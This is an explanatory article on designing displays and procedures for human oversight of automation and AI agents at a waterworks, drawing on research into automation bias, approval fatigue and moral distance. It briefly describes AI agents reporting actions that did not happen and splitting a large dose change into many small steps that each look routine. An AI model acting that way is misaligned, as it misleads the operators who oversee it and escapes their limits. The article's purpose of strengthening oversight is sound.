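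If the test detects 90% of contaminated samples and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, it will confirm about 86 of the 95 real cases and about 10 of the 495 false ones. A positive test therefore raises the probability from 16% to about 90%. A negative test lowers it to about 2%, still twice the usual rate, so the operator might reasonably take another sample an hour later. These figures hold only if the test and the program make their mistakes independently. If both used the same sensor, the test could repeat the program's error.

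The 16% also changes with conditions. Half of the warnings are right if heavy rain raises contamination to 5% of hours, but fewer than 2% are right if a dry spell lowers it to 0.1%. A fixed "1 in 6" would be much too low in the first case and much too high in the second, so the program should use the contamination rate for the current conditions and show which rate it used. The waterworks also has to record whether each warning was right. The program warns about once every 17 hours, so collecting 100 results takes around ten weeks and still leaves a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

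Research on showing uncertainty has had mixed results. DST Group, the Australian defence research organisation, describes one study in which trust rose only when the display included uncertainty and another in which showing reasoning raised trust but showing uncertainty did not. Perceived usability improved in one experiment and fell in another. The display should lead operators to trust each warning according to how reliable it is, so higher trust is the wrong goal for a warning that is usually false.

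Recent experiments have found no clear benefit from showing people how confident an AI is in its advice. In the 2024 experiment with uncrewed vehicles, participants relied less on advice marked as less confident, so they rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good, with no overall improvement. In the second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, half of the 56 students saw Caskade's confidence as a percentage. They followed its wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for the other students, but this difference could be due to chance.

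But the percentages Caskade showed in that experiment were a poor guide to its reliability. On the hardest problems, it showed 65 to 69% confidence and was right 59% of the time. On the easiest, it showed 75 to 80% and was always right. Its reliability differed by 41 points but its displayed confidence by only about 10, so students had little reason to treat the cases differently. Neither experiment tested a message that combined how many past warnings had been right with an action to take. The argument for the "1 in 6" message is based on arithmetic, so a waterworks should try the message with its own operators before relying on it.

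### AI-written summaries and generated screens

Language models can now summarize a night's alarms and readings in a paragraph for the next shift, or assemble a screen for the current problem. Most of the work published on such displays in 2026 consists of design proposals rather than trials with crews.

A summary can mislead by omission. "Dosing stable overnight, one brief pump deviation" may be accurate but leave out that somebody shelved the low-chlorine alarm. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes a way to catch such problems in AI-written medication instructions for patients. Software scores each text for readability, fidelity to the source and factual consistency, and sends it to a human reviewer if a score is too low, a dose contradicts the medical record, or a required safety warning is missing. Jerry and colleagues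 treat the scores as signs of risk, not proof that a text is sound. They have built the system but have not yet tested it with users.

The waterworks could adapt these checks by having software compare every number in the summary with the recorded data and require every high-priority alarm and every shelved alarm to appear. The alarm list should come straight from the control system, with the AI's paragraph underneath, so that any alarm the text omits is still visible. These rules would not catch a misleading interpretation, such as describing a pump that nobody has repaired as a "brief deviation", but linking each sentence to the readings behind it would make interpretations quicker to check.

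Generated screens carry a greater risk because the software decides what is relevant before the operator sees anything. If it wrongly concludes that the scale under the chlorine drum has failed, it may bring up the scale's maintenance page and remove the bars that would show a failing pump. The screen would then seem to confirm the diagnosis because the contrary evidence was missing.

For her master's thesis, *When Interfaces Adapt*, Öberg (2026) interviewed eight operators about adaptive screens for the oil and gas industry. From the interviews and earlier research, she drew six design principles that favour limited, predictable changes. Under these principles, operators should keep authority over the interface, and information should stay where they expect to find it. Six designers who tried the principles in a workshop found them easiest to apply to familiar matters such as alarm handling.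 Öberg did not test a working screen, and a few interviews cannot show whether one would help in an emergency. Still, her principles fit what is known about overview displays. The waterworks could keep its overview fixed, confine generated material to one labelled panel, and give the operator one key that restores the standard view.

### Displays for supervising AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out a series of actions towards a goal, instead of giving one recommendation at a time. Suppose a water company uses agents to read instruments, adjust pumps, order chemicals and book repairs at many sites, and together they take 10,000 actions in a 12-hour shift. If each log entry has 20 words, an operator reading 240 words a minute would need almost 14 hours to read the 200,000-word log. Asking the operator to approve every action would not solve this, because people soon tire of approving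 things.

The company still needs the full log so that investigators can trace failures afterwards. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish automation whose failures can be traced in this way from automation that operators can understand while it runs. The operator needs a much smaller display, and the harm table can help designers choose what goes on it.

Perhaps 9,700 of the actions only read data, 280 make routine changes, and 20 affect equipment listed in the harm table. The display can show those 20 individually, about one every 36 minutes, and give the 280 as totals for each piece of equipment. The totals should include the combined effect of the changes, because an agent allowed to lower the chlorine dose by at most 0.1 milligrams at a time can still halve it in ten steps, each of which would look routine.

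An agent's report of its own work, such as "Standby pump started", needs the same caution as the valve light at Three Mile Island. The display should put the measured flow beside the report and highlight any mismatch.

Reading a random sample of the log can reveal common mistakes but is likely to miss rare ones. If 2% of the actions contain a mistake, an operator who reads 100 of the 10,000 has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one. If only five actions in the whole shift are harmful, the chance falls to about 5%, so the company needs automatic checks for rare dangerous actions.

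Jerry and colleagues suggest that supervisors also watch overall patterns, such as the number of alerts, the share of cases that go to a human reviewer, and repeated corrections of the same kind. For the agents, a sudden fall in cases referred to a person could be as worrying as a rise, since the check may have stopped working. The log should record what triggered each referral, which part of the work it concerned, and who had to resolve it.

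The third nuclear experiment provides the closest evidence from professional crews, and it counts against the obvious design, a separate dashboard of the agents' activity. Until someone tests alternatives with trained operators, it seems wiser to mark an agent's changes on the pump or valve it altered, with the time and reason, and to show the separate activity list only when the operator wants to investigate.

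## Keeping operators checking when automation is usually right

A display can mark each pump or valve that an agent has changed, but the marks help only if the operator looks at them. After a thousand correct changes, looking starts to feel like a waste of time, and it usually is. The difficulty is getting operators to keep looking so that they catch the occasional wrong change.

### How attention drifts away from reliable equipment

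Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had treated as separate problems, and traced both largely to attention. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. An operator who has to answer the phone, book in a chlorine delivery and adjust a valve by hand takes the time from whatever seems least likely to go wrong, usually the automated pump. Automation bias works partly the same way, since a person who already has advice gives less attention to readings that could contradict it. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

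Operators who stop checking then usually see nothing go wrong, which reinforces the habit. Suppose the waterworks pump fails at night once in ten years on average. An operator who never checks it has about a 90% chance of getting through a year without consequences, because (1 − 1/3,650)^365 ≈ 0.90. Each uneventful night seems to show that the checks were unnecessary. A colleague who does check sees the same quiet nights and has less time for other work.

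In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long participants worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures affected participants more strongly than periods of smooth running did. At the waterworks, however, the first failure an operator learns from could leave the town without safe water.

Competition between tasks may not fully explain complacency. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the work demands little. Consider an operator who only watches the dosing screen all night. He should do well if competing tasks cause complacency, but may do badly if low demand shrinks his capacity. In that case, a manager who removes his other duties to help him concentrate may make things worse. Both accounts could apply to the same operator, the first during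 a storm and the second on a quiet night.

### When checking less is reasonable

Nobody can check everything, so calling an operator complacent requires a standard for how much they should have checked. That standard should not depend on whether the automation happened to fail.

The waterworks figures give a standard for how often to check. The operator has to start a hand test within 95 minutes of a pump fault, and the scale under the chlorine drum takes about 13 minutes to show the fault. In the worst case, he looks at the scale just before the fault becomes visible, so his next look has to come within 95 − 13 = 82 minutes. A check every 80 minutes, or nine in a 12-hour shift, is enough. Checking every ten minutes gains little, but an operator who checks only twice a night is complacent even if the pump never fails during his career.

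The calculation assumes that the operator's checks are the only protection. If a well-tested alarm compares the drum's weight with the pump's command, the operator can reasonably leave most of the checking to the alarm and confirm once a shift that it and the scale work. The alarm is the better arrangement in any case. Nine one-minute checks a night for ten years take about 550 hours and find one failure. Protecting 80,000 people is worth that much time, but the work is dreadfully tedious.

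### Errors with an aid that is usually right

The flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which nearly everyone followed at least one wrong directive, also compared people with and without an aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty undergraduates kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The researchers told the students who had the aid that it could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate.

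| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) states in its abstract that participants without automation outperformed those with it. That is true for the events the aid missed, but over all 100 events the student participants with the aid did better. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. Whether the overall gain is worth the extra errors depends on the events, since at a waterworks one of the 12 failures could make people ill.

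The aid announced 94% of events, but the students estimated about 81% on average. They missed events on their own gauges even though they believed the aid missed almost one in five, so a notice saying "this system can make mistakes" would have told them nothing new.

The tracking result fits the attention account poorly. If the students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not improve significantly. They also reported the same difficulty and effort as the group without the aid. Some of the attention they took off the gauges may have gone unused, as Young and Stanton's theory would suggest.

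Wrong advice seems more dangerous than missing advice. The students followed 65% of the wrong directives and missed 41% of the unannounced events. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues found that at the first failure after a run of correct advice, wrong advice harmed accuracy far more than missing advice did.

The students faced 12 failures in 67 minutes of work, and nothing depended on the outcome. Control-room operators know their plant better and care more about it, which should help them, but they may go years without a failure.

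### Making people answer for their checking

Managers often respond to such errors by reminding people that they are accountable, which has worked in studies of students. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made one group accountable for overall performance and another for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups showed less automation bias than participants who were not accountable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 students identifying friends and enemies in a simulated combat task. Students whose decision aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

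Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Imposing accountability on them made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance cross-checked the automation more. The researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, so it may just mean that careful pilots describe themselves as accountable.

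Still, the contrast is plausible, because a student in a laboratory has no responsibility until an experimenter assigns some, while a pilot already has so much that one more reminder changes little. If that is right, a line in the night operator's contract will improve checking less than anything that makes the operator feel more responsible, and requiring a signature under each recommendation may not improve it at all.

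### Training people on failures

Operators can also experience their first automation failure in training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and proposed repairs. All the students first learned to find faults by hand, and the researchers warned them that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid failed to report two of ten faults during training. All the students then used the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. It missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

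Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed the first silent fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. That single real failure nearly closed the gap, with 22% and 18% missing the second fault. The students who had experienced failures also called up more readings while nothing seemed wrong, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

Their training did not help participants detect the false diagnosis. About 74% of all participants ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe found the reverse. Students who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust only the functions they have seen fail, which is sensible, so training has to cover each way in which the automation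 can fail. For the waterworks, that includes at least an alarm that fails to sound, a false "no action" and a wrong diagnosis of the pump.

The experiment also shows how much checking protects people. For each fault, the researchers listed the readings needed to verify the diagnosis and counted how many the student had looked at. Students who caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who fell for it. But a fifth of the students who fell for it had called up every reading that proved the advice wrong, so people can look at contrary readings without taking them in.

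All the testing took place on the same day as the training, so it did not measure how long the benefit lasts. Refresher sessions seem necessary because quiet nights lead people to stop checking. A waterworks would have to test its own staff to find out how often to run the sessions.

### The dispute over degree of automation

If people stop checking automation that usually works, giving it more of the job might make its failures worse. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* by combining data from 18 experiments. They ranked each system by its degree of automation, which rises as the machine takes over later stages of the work (from gathering information to deciding and acting) or does more within a stage. At the waterworks, a program that only displays the cloudiness of the river has a low degree of automation,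 one that recommends a dose has a higher degree, and one that sets the dose itself has the highest of the three.

More automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack model, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

An invented comparison shows what is at stake for a designer. Suppose operators who set the dose themselves, with advice from a program, make 12 small dosing errors a year, and a program that sets the dose makes 2. Either way, the program fails badly once every two years. Operators who set the dose catch 90% of these failures, and those who only watch catch 60%:

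extra failures missed = 0.5 a year × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.15 a year

Full automation therefore prevents ten small dosing errors a year and adds 0.15 missed failures. It does net harm if a missed failure is more than 10 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 67 times as bad as a small dosing error, and unsafe water for a whole town could easily be that bad. If watching does not lower the share of failures that operators catch, full automation adds no missed failures and the waterworks should use it.

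Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the model with licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures on a full-scope nuclear simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although the model predicted it would fall. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

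Jamieson and Skraaning argue, in a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, that simple and complex systems differ in kind. They say complex systems behave in ways that nobody can deduce from the parts, so they would rather base design principles on studies of such systems than derive predictions from a general model. Wickens (2017) defends the model in his own reply to Kaber, *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. He argues that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet at least some of the doubts about its use in design.

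### What could reconcile the findings

A small sample is part of the explanation. Researchers can seldom recruit many licensed crews for simulator studies, so a real drop in performance after failures could easily go undetected. But a small sample is unlikely to make a fall in situation awareness look like a significant rise.

Where the freed attention goes may matter more. In many laboratory tasks, participants have an unrelated second job, such as tracking a target, which absorbs their spare attention when automation takes over the monitoring. A nuclear crew that no longer has to work through a procedure by hand can spend the time looking at the plant. On this reading, the attention account predicts both results, and a designer should ask what else competes for the operator's attention. For example, a waterworks operator can use the spare time to watch the contact tank, as the crews can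 watch the plant, unless they have to run a second works by telephone, which would occupy them as the second job occupied the students.

The kind of automation differed too. The crews were carrying out procedures that the plant's engineers had settled in advance, so a trained operator could recognise a wrong step. The aids in the student experiments produced a new judgement each time. Onnasch and colleagues found the drawbacks most likely where automation goes beyond analysing information and begins to select actions. An AI program that picks a chlorine dose based on the state of the river is closer to the students' aids than to a written procedure.

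Using less automation does not eliminate complacency either. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared three aids and found complacency and automation bias with all of them. Participants had trouble returning to manual work only after using the most automated one.

None of these experiments reproduces years of uneventful shifts. Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so the results probably overstate how well crews would perform in an automated plant. The safest reading for the waterworks is that the trade-off is a real possibility when automation advises operators which action to take, and less of a concern when it runs sequences they know thoroughly.

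### Countermeasures compared

| Measure | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data beside the advice | A sensor and some space on the screen | Makes checking possible, but students still followed wrong advice with accurate gauges in view |
| Operator's judgement before the advice appears | A minute or two per decision | Some support from AI-assisted decision tasks, not from control rooms |
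| Forced reasons | Typing, and resentment | Indirect: accountability helped students but not pilots |
| Planted test cases | Software, and the risk that staff take a real fault for a test | Indirect: experience of failures sharply cut missed faults in a small student sample |
| Rotation | Extra staff and more handovers | Mostly theory |
| Changing who does what | Redesign, and possibly worse routine performance | Strong in laboratories, contradicted by licensed crews |

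Raw data comes first because the other measures depend on it. An operator cannot form a judgement, give a reason or catch a planted error without evidence that is independent of the advice. The data should also stay in view. In a study by Bahner and colleagues, students had to click to see each reading, which vanished after ten seconds. On average, they looked at only 60% of what they needed.

Asking for the operator's judgement first is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) lists these functions among the designs that aim to reduce over-reliance by making people reflect more on recommendations. The dosing screen could ask the operator to look at a jar of river water and enter a dose before it shows the program's figure. If the operator enters 2.4 milligrams a litre and the program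 proposes 1.5, the gap is hard to overlook. At two minutes each, 20 decisions take 40 minutes of a shift, but 300 would take ten hours, so the measure suits only decisions that appear in the harm table. It is unsuitable in an emergency, and it could make people cling to a poor first guess when the program is right.

Requiring operators to enter a reason is useful if the reason must include a fact they can get only by looking. Staff can enter "Agree with recommendation" without thinking, and after a week they will paste it. To fill in "Drum weight now: __ kg", they have to read the scale. Even this can become the mindless logging that Bainbridge described, so the software should compare the entry with the expected weight.

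Operators first see the automation fail in training, and planted errors keep giving them that experience on the job. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage. The waterworks could occasionally show a false recommendation and record whether the operator challenges it. If the program is wrong once in 2,000 recommendations and the company plants an error in one of every 50, about 40 of every 41 errors the operator sees are tests. He may start to treat a real error as a drill, so the required response has to be the same for both. A hand test of the water is suitable because it does no harm, and the software can reveal that the error was planted once the operator starts taking the sample. The software must never carry out a planted recommendation, and it should cancel the exercise as soon as a real alarm arrives.

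Testing each operator with 12 planted errors a year can show that a crew is paying attention, but it gives far too little data to rank its members. An operator who catches 9 of the 12 has a measured rate of 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Using the results for discipline would also teach staff to look for planted errors instead of real faults.

If underload reduces attention, rotating an operator from one quiet screen to another achieves little. A spell of sampling or maintenance might help more. Each handover also takes time and can lose information, such as which alarms the last operator shelved.

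Reassigning tasks between the operator and the program is the most expensive measure, but the only one that removes the need to monitor something that almost never fails. The operator could set the dose while the program checks for mistakes, since monotony does not make software less reliable. This seems worth some loss of routine accuracy where the harm is severe and the program's reasoning is hard to check. Elsewhere, it makes sense to start with raw data and failure training, because they are cheap and do little damage if they don't work.

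### Approval prompts for AI agents

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they act. People tend to stop checking when they receive a long series of requests and almost all of them are acceptable, so asking for permission provides less control than it appears to.

The water company's agents make 280 routine changes in a 12-hour shift and 20 that affect equipment in the harm table. If they request approval for all 300, the operator sees a prompt every 2.4 minutes on average. If one of those requests is harmful, an operator who approves every request without reading it is still right in 299 cases out of 300.

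The approval rate doesn't show whether operators are checking requests. If 0.3% of requests are harmful, a careless operator who approves everything has a rate of 100%, and a perfect operator has a rate of 99.7%. A high rate is therefore not proof of either approval fatigue or smooth cooperation. The share of harmful requests that operators refuse is a more useful measure, but real ones are rare, so a company would have to plant some to measure it. The time operators spend on each prompt and whether they open the readings behind it are weaker signs of checking.

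Organisations can make it reasonable for operators to accept the system's proposals without checking them. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a researcher's commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that scarce time and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. It also argues that people gradually lose the ability to detect errors, especially when questioning the system is more trouble than an independent check seems to be worth. At the water company, an operator can approve a request with one click, but refusing might take ten minutes of investigation and a conversation with a manager about the delay. An operator who has had two such conversations about requests that proved harmless will probably avoid a third.

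More prompts make this worse. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 300 checks would take 50 hours, which is impossible in a 12-hour shift. The 20 that matter would take 3 hours 20 minutes. The company should let the agents make routine changes within fixed limits, including a limit on the combined effect of many small steps, and keep prompts for those 20. Each prompt should show the measured state, the change and who could be harmed. The manager should also occasionally ask about approvals, so that operators don't only have to defend refusals.

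### Monotonous work as a cause of failure

Most of these measures assume that lapses come from how an individual handles information. Faas and colleagues, who ran the workshops on checking AI-marked tests, argue that the job itself can cause them. Overseers monitor a system for long periods, and the work can become monotonous, stressful or detached from the expertise that qualified them for it. Research on interfaces has concentrated on what overseers understand and control, but overseers also have to stay willing to do the work. Those who have lost interest may not use their displays or authority, even if the displays are excellent and they have full authority to act.

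They draw on a model from organisational psychology called SMART, after five features of good work. Applied to the waterworks, they might look like this:

- Stimulating: the shift includes some problems to solve, not only a screen to watch.
- Mastery: the operator learns whether past decisions to accept or reject advice were right.
- Autonomous: he can choose which of the program's decisions to examine, and how.
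- Relational: he can discuss a doubtful case with a colleague or the laboratory.
- Tolerable: the number of checks fits into the shift.

The workshops show why pleasant work and effective oversight need separate attention. Participants preferred looking for mistakes where they knew the AI was weak, or making sure borderline cases were fair, to going through every test. Both approaches put effort where errors are likely. But participants also liked concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. An operator who did the same would check the simple decisions and leave the difficult ones to the program.

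The evidence supports the argument better as an explanation of motivation than of accidents. A 20-minute exercise cannot show how months of night shifts affect a person, and the workshops collected opinions and paper designs but did not measure whether people with better jobs catch more errors. The wider claim rests on research into other kinds of work. It is consistent with Young and Stanton's theory of underload, which leads to the same practical advice without reference to motivation.

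At the waterworks, the advice might mean leaving the alarm to compare pump and drum, and having the night operator test the water by hand three times instead of checking a scale nine times. Sampling takes skill, gets him out of his chair, and brings him into contact with the water the town is about to drink. It also gives him evidence that is independent of both the pump and the program. Three tests in 12 hours are too few to catch a pump failure in time, so the alarm still has to do that, but they can reveal that the alarm has stopped working.

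## Showing who is affected and how badly

Testing the water by hand puts the night operator in contact with it, but during his shift he knows about the people who will drink it only from memory or from the screen. Cummings argues that harm to people at risk is easier to accept when the screen hides or trivialises them. Experiments support part of this argument. The experience of drone crews suggests that a detailed view of the people affected can also harm the operator.

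### Cummings's argument about moral buffers

Cummings first made the argument about weapons. *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) concerns weapons that need a person only when their goal changes, and swarms, which remove people even further from the decisions. In 2006, Cummings extended the argument to any interface that affects human life, including medical devices and emergency response. It has roughly five steps:

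1. People hold back from harming others partly because they perceive the suffering.
2. An interface puts physical and emotional distance between operators and the people they affect, so operators perceive less of it.
3. Euphemisms and light-hearted graphics add to the emotional distance.
4. Automated systems often confine each operator to a small part of the work, so operators may not understand what their actions contribute to.
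5. Operators therefore feel less responsible and may approve harm that they would refuse to do in person.

She claims only that a buffer can form. She also thinks operators may come to see the computer as the decision-maker, which is an issue for command design.

Cummings's evidence for the effect of distance comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments and from Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist. Grossman argues that resistance to killing is strongest in hand-to-hand combat and weakest in a bomber. He reports many refusals to fight at close quarters and virtually none at long range. But soldiers at close quarters are also in more danger than a bomber crew, so fear could account for some of the refusals.

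Cummings's example of a euphemism is "distant punishment", a military term for killing from afar. Her example of a graphic is a cheerful cartoon dog that served as the help feature in a military planning tool. She considers whether a friendly figure might relieve planners already under stress, but argues that making the task more fun is the wrong way to do that. Planners might not notice the dog, and Cummings did not compare those who saw it with those who did not, so the example illustrates her claim but is not evidence for it.

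On compartmentalised work, she cites research on social loafing, in which people take less responsibility for a task shared with a group. She suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, but notes that researchers know much less about groups that work through computers.

### Milgram's experiments on distance

Milgram, in *Obedience to Authority*, describes experiments at Yale in the early 1960s in which an experimenter told participants to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer. The shocks rose from 15 to 450 volts in 30 steps. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but the participants did not know this. Whenever a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. Milgram counted the participants who went all the way to 450 volts, and he varied how close they were to the learner:

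| Where the learner was | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another room, pounding on the wall at 300 volts | 65% |
| Another room, with audible protests | 62.5% |
| The same room | 40% |
| The same room, with the participant pressing the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 30% |

*Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, a textbook table from Macmillan, gives the figures for participants in a separate room from the learner and in the same room. Miller (2014) reports that when participants had to touch the learner, 70% defied the experimenter and 30% obeyed. Summaries often confuse this result with the one for merely sharing a room, where 60% refused. Cummings, for example, writes that 70% refused when the learner was in sight. The distinction matters for displays because a screen can show operators a person but cannot make them touch that person.

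Each condition had 40 participants. Moving the learner into the same room reduced the number who obeyed from 25 to 16, which is moderately strong evidence that closeness matters. Adding touch reduced the number further to 12, but a difference of four people could easily be due to chance.

The results for separate rooms may be more useful to a display designer. According to Scientific American, almost every participant in a pilot study continued to 450 volts when the learner gave no sign of distress. The learner's pounding on the wall apparently made about a third of participants stop, and replacing it with spoken protests made almost no further difference. If that pattern carried over to screens, a plain sign that people are being harmed would have most of the effect of a vivid one. But the pilot study may have differed from the later experiments in other ways, and no participant was looking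 at a screen.

The comparisons also share a weakness. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb, quoted in Medical Xpress (2024), points out that Milgram ran these conditions at different times, with men only, and compared them afterwards. Across 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, closeness to the learner was one of eight factors that predicted obedience. The larger sample makes a fluke less likely, but the comparison is still between groups tested at different times.

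Milgram's most striking support for Cummings comes from a version of the experiment in which someone else operated the switch and the participant only helped with the procedure. In that version, 92.5% of participants carried on to the end. Milgram observed that participants became absorbed in technical details, reading the words carefully and pressing the switches precisely, while losing sight of what the procedure was doing to the learner. Afterwards, many said that they had only done what they were told. He did not think they had invented this as an excuse, although people who have just done something shameful have a reason to say it.

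Milgram's participants were all ordered to hurt someone, whereas a waterworks operator is supposed to prevent harm and nobody is urging him to cause it. The results therefore suggest that distance from a victim weakens people's restraint against doing harm, but they do not show that it makes people less watchful.

*Technologically Facilitated Remoteness Increases Killing Behavior* (Rutchick et al., 2017) tested conditions closer to remote operation. Participants used a machine that they believed was killing ladybirds, and those who operated it from another room over a video link chose to kill more than those in the same room as the machine. The link between remoteness and harm therefore seems to hold when people act through a screen, but results from insects in a laboratory may not apply to people in a town.

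### Display features and Bandura's mechanisms

Bandura's list of the ways people switch off self-blame helps to separate the features that Cummings groups together, because each works differently and has different evidence behind it:

| Feature of the display | Mechanism it might support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People appear as a symbol or not at all | Ignoring consequences, dehumanisation | Milgram and Rutchick tested distance, not symbols |
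| "Quality event" instead of "unsafe water" | Euphemistic labelling | An example from Cummings, without a test on a display |
| Cheerful or game-like graphics | Minimising consequences | An example from Cummings, without a test |
| Each operator sees one step of the work | Diffusion of responsibility | Milgram's divided task, which involved no display |
| Advice looks like a settled decision | Displacement of responsibility | Milgram tested a human authority, not software |

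A waterworks can reasonably rename a "quality event" without waiting for an experiment, because the change costs nothing and makes the message clearer. Rebuilding the display around pictures of customers would need better evidence, partly because of what has happened to people who see those they affect.

### What drone crews add

Longo reviews research suggesting that distance alone does not make people indifferent. A drone crew's sensors can give it an intimate view of people thousands of kilometres away, whom it cannot help. Because crew members face no danger themselves, they also lack the sense of permission that combatants usually draw from personal risk. Longo adds that some operators feel remorse even when they have broken no rule and nobody holds them responsible.

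Devitt's (2022) chapter on responsibility in military teams that include AI cites a 2019 air force study in which 6.15% of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder. Other research she cites found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews than among pilots of crewed aircraft. She stresses that most drone pilots do the job without such injuries. The figures do not isolate the effect of the screen, because many crews also work awkward shifts, often alone, and go home to their families after each one.

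Cummings's argument can accommodate these findings if the moral buffer depends on how much detail operators see rather than on their physical distance from the target. An officer who sends a missile to a set of coordinates sees nobody, while a drone crew at a similar distance may watch the same people at length and then has to inspect the damage. On this reading, designers have considerable control over the buffer because they choose how much detail to show, but they can also remove too much of the buffer.

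Devitt describes a range with moral disengagement at one end and moral injury at the other. Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that one holds to be wrong. In her scheme, disengaged operators feel too little responsibility, and injured ones feel more than their part in a complex system warrants. Between these lies moral engagement, in which operators feel responsible in proportion to their part. She identifies two routes to injury:

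- An extreme moral witness experiences the humanity of a target so intensely that harming the person violates the operator's own beliefs.
- A person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a failure that the wider system largely caused. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term.

Devitt leaves it to each country to decide how strongly operators should experience the harm they do, but she considers it negligent to build a system without deciding. She suggests using AI to limit how long operators see disturbing images, or to divide the images among a team. She does not resolve two problems with this approach. Someone still has to look closely enough to notice that the damage was worse than expected, and an operator who sees only a softened version may approve the next attack too easily.

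The range is a way of thinking about design, not a measured scale. A person might move from one end to the other, for example by becoming numb after months of distress, so a display that keeps operators engaged in their first week could affect them differently by the end of the year.

At a waterworks, moral injury would more likely come from failing to prevent harm. If a night operator is not allowed to close the outlet and cannot reach the duty manager, a picture of the hospital would only leave them with a memory that troubles them for years. A display should show the people at risk only when it also shows something useful that the operator has the power to do for them.

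### Eight tutors and a missing feedback loop

Operators may also lose touch with the people they affect because they never learn what their work achieved. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant discussed exercises with the course's 159 students. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

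In a workshop after six weeks, the tutors described the work as repetitive, and seven of the eight questioned whether their comments had any effect. One said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

In week nine, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share interesting ones with other tutors, message students and receive comments on their own reviews. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions once, mainly so that it would explain context more briefly and give away less in its hints.

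Tutors liked choosing their own conversations, and sharing them created a sense of community. Ratings of mastery, one of the SMART features of good work, rose for seven tutors and stayed level for the eighth. But in the final workshop, all eight still discussed how unclear their impact was. The messages let some tutors address specific errors but created little connection, because the students were anonymous and could not reply. Ratings of how connected the work was to other people stayed the same or fell for seven of the eight.

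Faas and colleagues attribute the tutors' remaining doubt about their impact to a missing feedback loop. The doubt was largely justified, because the tutors' comments changed the assistant only once. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students. An interface that thanked tutors for "improving the assistant" after every comment might have raised their spirits, but it would have misled them.

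The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One noticed that they had marked something as a fault in one conversation and its opposite as a fault in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and show where people disagree about it, but somebody with authority has to choose it. Similarly, a waterworks has to decide which dose counts as unsafe before its software can show operators that they prevented harm.

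Eight tutors are too few for statistical tests. They had about three weeks with the new interface, and all the changes came at once, near the end of term, when other work was piling up. The study did not measure whether tutors caught more of the assistant's errors, and a poor hint in a statistics exercise does much less harm than unsafe water. The study is still valuable because few researchers have followed overseers through months of ordinary work.

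### Four ways to show the consequence at the waterworks

Suppose that the pump fails at 02:00, as before, and poorly disinfected water will start to leave the contact tank at 04:00. The display could express the consequence in several ways:

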